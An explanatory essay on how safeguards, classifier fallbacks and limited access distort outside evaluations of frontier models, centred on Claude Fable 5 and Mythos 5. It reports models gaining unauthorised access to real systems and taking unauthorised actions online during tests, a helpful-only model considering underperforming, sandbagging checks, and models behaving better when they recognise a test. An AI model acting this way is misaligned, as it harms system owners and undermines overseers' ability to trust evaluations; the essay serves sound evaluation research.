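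A version without safeguards may still hold back. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that a helpful-only version tended to consider refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of biology tasks that were harmful or had both good and bad uses. Anthropic thinks this didn't significantly affect its conclusions. It also expected the helpful-only version and the final model to have similar dangerous abilities, but it didn't compare them directly.

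In 2024, Stephen Casper and others argued that sending a model questions and reading its answers isn't enough for a rigorous audit. The early essay *AI companies aren’t really using external evaluators* proposed giving evaluators somewhat deeper access than users will have. If testers can't get dangerous help from a model without filters, users are less likely to be able to get it from the same model with filters.

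*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators still often have limited access and information, and little time. The European Union's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* names METR, Apollo Research and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) among the evaluators that lack the time and access for rigorous tests. Apollo Research (2026) wants access to models' internals because a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than after release.

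Anthropic gives some outside evaluators a version of a model without harmlessness training, some a version with it, and some both. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it also promises US government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which have the same weights, on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted organisations, at first mainly for defending computer systems, with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Fable 5 went to the general public, with classifiers that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to train other models on its answers.

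What happened to a flagged request depended on how the user reached the model. In Anthropic's apps, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the app told the user. The developer interface returned a refusal with a reason by default, though developers could choose to send refused requests to Opus. Claude Code switched to Opus automatically. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model had answered.

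At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Benchmarks often trigger them more frequently because science and security questions are more common in benchmarks than in ordinary use. In Anthropic's own run of Terminal-Bench 2.1, 20.9% of Fable's attempts switched to Opus partway through. Anthropic published no Fable score for ProgramBench, in which a model has to rebuild a program from its compiled form, because the cybersecurity classifiers block the task.

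Outside the flagged areas, Mythos 5 and Fable 5 scored almost the same. On SWE-bench Pro, for example, Mythos scored 80.3% and Fable scored 80%. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Mythos scored 88.0%, Fable 84.3% and Opus 4.8 82.7%, which put Fable 3.7 points behind Mythos. If the 20.9% of attempts that switched to Opus had succeeded at Opus's average rate, Fable would have been only about 1.1 points behind (20.9% of the 5.3-point gap between Mythos and Opus). The classifiers may have flagged the tasks on which Mythos was furthest ahead of Opus, or switching models midway may have lowered the success rate. With only 89 tasks, chance could also explain some of the difference.

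### How four evaluators dealt with the refusals

Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 before its release, let Opus 4.8 answer the flagged requests, and published the combined result. Fable came first on the company's Intelligence Index with 64.9, and about 8% of the tasks involved a switch to Opus. The score is a fair measure of the product with fallback turned on, but it partly reflects Opus's answers.

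Differences between Artificial Analysis's test and Anthropic's, rather than the safeguards, probably explain most of the 6-point gap between Fable and Mythos 5 on Humanity's Last Exam. Artificial Analysis gave Fable 53%, with fallback on 9% of tasks, while Anthropic reports 59.0% for Mythos 5 without tools. Opus 4.8 also scored about 4 points lower in Artificial Analysis's test than in Anthropic's.

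An average over many subjects can hide a model's refusal to answer most questions in one of them. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports a high rate of refusals through the developer interface, especially on biology and cybersecurity questions. Vals AI ran its tests with Opus 4.8 as a fallback and, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, also published scores that counted every refusal as a failure. Under that scoring, Fable's average on the Vals Index barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its GPQA-Diamond score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which took it from second place to 94th.

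Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents, separated the tasks that Fable did alone from those that Opus took over.

| Tasks | Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Done by Fable alone | 22.8% | 23.8% |
| All tasks, with Opus taking over some | 22.0% | 24.0% |

The two were almost level on the tasks that Fable did alone. On tasks where Opus took over, the pass rate was 17.6%. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* puts Fable's refusals at about 35% of tasks, but this doesn't fit the pass rates. If the 22.0% is a simple average over all tasks, Opus took over only about 15% of them. The 35% may count something else, such as individual attempts.

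A model can be missing from a leaderboard for reasons unrelated to its ability. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5. To keep its private questions secret, ARC Prize requires developers not to store them, but Anthropic stores all traffic to Fable and Mythos for 30 days to detect attacks. Anthropic promises not to train models on the data. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) did report verified scores for another Anthropic model in July.

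### What the two GPQA scores measure

Let a be the share of questions that Fable answered, F its accuracy on them, and O the accuracy of Opus on the rest. The two scores are then

refusals counted as failures = a × F = 55.56%

with fallback = a × F + (1 − a) × O = 93.18%.

If both scores come from the same run, the 37.62-point difference is all correct answers from Opus. The classifiers must have blocked at least that share of the questions, so Fable answered at most 62.38% of them. Fable got 55.56% of all the questions right, so its accuracy on those it answered was at least 55.56 / 62.38, or 89%. If the two models were equally accurate, each got about 93% of the questions it answered right, and the classifiers blocked about 40%.

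The 93.18% score estimates how often someone with fallback turned on gets a correct answer to this kind of question, and the 55.56% score estimates the same for a developer who leaves it off. Neither measures the underlying model's scientific knowledge. Anthropic's score of 94.1% for Mythos 5 comes closer to measuring it, though Anthropic ran the test itself and few outsiders had access to the model.

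If an evaluator published both Fable scores with the share of blocked questions, readers could work out Fable's accuracy on the questions it answered. The blocked questions may be harder or easier than the others, so that accuracy may not hold for the full set.

### Limits that users couldn't see

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that gave users no sign when it was active. It applied to requests about developing the most advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them. According to the original system card, quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), Anthropic would make Fable's answers to these requests less effective instead of switching to another model. Its methods would include changing the prompt and steering the model's internal activity. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer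 than 0.1% of organisations.

Sayash Kapoor objected that evaluators could no longer tell whether the model had failed or a safeguard had blocked it. An evaluator can count open refusals, but a deliberately weakened answer looks like an ordinary mistake. According to Anthropic, early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures. An evaluator who didn't know about the safeguard would have blamed such failures on the model.

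Such requests make up only 0.03% of ordinary use, but they might make up most of a test of AI research. In METR's pilot study, for example, people used Fable 5 to make a training program run faster. A hidden limit on that kind of work could make a model look less useful than it is, and neither the participants nor the researchers would know about it.

Anthropic's stated reason was that Fable might speed up other developers who would build equally risky systems without similar protections. Anthropic's terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, and the company argued that a technical limit would also stop people who ignored the terms. Critics accused Anthropic of secret sabotage, and some objected that it could still use its best model for the same research.

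Anthropic changed course within about a day. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said, according to Goldman (2026) in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. The company kept the restriction but made it visible, so evaluators can now count the flagged requests, which go to an Opus model. They knew about the original, hidden version only because Anthropic had described it in a 319-page document, and they might never have found it by testing.

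### The same name for a changing product

On 12 June, Anthropic suspended both models after the US government placed export controls on them. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Fable returned on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier, which Anthropic said would flag more harmless coding requests.

Mercor, the company behind the APEX benchmarks, then tested Fable again. On APEX-SWE, a set of software tasks, its score on integration tasks fell from 61.33% to 59.33%, while its score on finding faults using data recorded by running software fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. The average of the two fell from 65.5% to 54.8%. On APEX-Agents, which covers office work, its score went from 43.6% to 43.3%. Mercor attributes the loss to the added safeguards. Anthropic had announced no change to the underlying model, so a reader who saw only the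 two APEX-SWE scores might wrongly conclude that the model had become worse at programming.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) reports that the next change, a retrained classifier, instead reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. By then, flagged biology requests went to Claude Opus 5. A test of Fable 5 in June and another in late August could therefore differ both in how many questions Fable answered and in which model answered the rest. Evaluators need to report the test date and the fallback model along with the tested model's name.

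Claude Fable 5.1 followed on 1 September, and refusals remained frequent. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports one set of scores with Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 as fallbacks, and another that counts every task the fallbacks helped on as a failure. The last column of the table is calculated from Vals AI's counts. SRE Bench tests how well models keep online services running.

| Test | Tasks with fallback | Score with fallback | Those tasks counted as failures | Tasks done by Fable 5.1 alone |
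| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 23 of 267 | 85.02% | 79.03% | 86.5% |
| SRE Bench | 195 of 262 | 22.90% | 10.69% | 41.8% |

The choice of scoring rule moves the Terminal-Bench result by only a few points, but on SRE Bench the highest figure is almost four times the lowest. Fable 5.1 worked alone on only 67 of the SRE tasks and solved 28 of them (41.8%). The classifiers didn't select those 67 at random, so 41.8% is a poor estimate of its score on the full set without safeguards.

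Credit is also hard to divide when a refusal comes late. LatchBio tested Fable 5.1 on biology benchmarks and found that on several, most refusals came after the model had started its analysis. By then, it had typically written about 1,900 tokens and run four commands. If Fable finds the right approach and Opus finishes the task, Fable deserves part of the credit, which can't be reflected by scoring the task as either a success or a failure for Fable.

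### Chatbots and voting questions

Safeguards can also make an app more accurate than the developer interface. In autumn 2026, the consultancy Dewey Square Group tested seven chatbots and AI search tools on real voters' questions for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that in October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote were wrong or out of date, and 5.9% had errors that could mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. The error rate was about one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT.

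Part of the test used Anthropic's developer interface. The company replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive there, according to McQue's (2026) report for the US broadcaster NPR, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. The nonprofit says it got comparable results on Claude's website. If so, the interface explains little of the high error rate. The best check would be to put the same questions to Claude through the interface and the website on the same day and publish both error rates.

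Meta made a stronger objection to an earlier election test, Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, which had used developer interfaces. A Meta spokesperson called the analysis "meaningless" because the public wouldn't ask Llama 2 about elections that way. Proof News accepted that the companies' own chatbots might do better or worse, but pointed out that other companies build apps on these interfaces, so voters may use the models without knowing it. The test was relevant to those apps, but it couldn't show how well Meta's own chatbot answered.

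### What METR had to take on trust

Even evaluators with special access rely on the developer for facts they can't check. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max lists assurances from OpenAI, including these:

- OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities.
- Training had put no direct pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning.
- OpenAI had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically.
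- OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results.

METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them, though it could partly test them against its own results. The model's 50% time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, in line with the trend from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes. But the 95% confidence interval ran from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. If OpenAI had withheld a technique that doubled the horizon, the true figure would have been 5 hours 24 minutes, still inside the interval. Agreement with the trend therefore only weakly supports the third assurance.

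OpenAI also let METR see the model's written reasoning, which ordinary users can't see. METR examined 81 transcripts and found no sign of sandbagging. This is useful evidence, but the sample was small. If the model had sandbagged in 2% of runs, there would still be about a 19% chance that a random sample of 81 contained no examples. Only 31 of the transcripts came from METR's main test tasks, and 11 of those were from an early version of the model.

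METR also had little time. It first received a version of the model on 4 November. On 12 November, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the version under test and said that METR should ideally repeat its evaluations. METR sent OpenAI a draft report two days later.

OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's report before publication. METR says the review was meant only to protect confidential information, and that METR didn't change any conclusions because of it. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information. METR therefore told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

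Access to internal records could replace some of these assurances with evidence. An evaluator could read the training records to check whether the developer had penalised certain kinds of reasoning, and might find a better scaffold by searching earlier test results. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) reports that key AI companies have committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations. How much this helps will depend on whether evaluators can choose which records to read and publish what they find.

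### The risks of wider access

A model without safeguards can cause harm during the test itself. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were running without cybersecurity safeguards so that evaluators could measure their full ability, and a mistake in an outside partner's test environment had left them connected to the internet. On 4 August, AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which AISI had deliberately given it internet access.

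*Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that by September, Anthropic had searched about 481 million transcripts and identified four evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet. The same partner had built all four. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames these incidents on poor operational security and the models' willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Evaluators need secure test environments and close monitoring as well as checks on their trustworthiness, because even well-meaning ones can make mistakes.

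Sharing the weights is riskier still, since every organisation that holds a copy is another target for thieves. Anthropic already thinks a determined and well-resourced state could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biology abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. Evaluators could avoid holding a copy by sending code to the developer's servers to fine-tune the model or measure its internal activity, and receiving only the results. But the developer might then see the test questions, which the ARC Prize Foundation wanted to avoid.

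Some improvements carry much less risk because they would not give more people access to an unsafeguarded model. A developer can label every answer with the model that produced it and the version of the classifier that was running. It can also give evaluators several weeks with the final model, whereas METR had two days between the bug warning and its draft.
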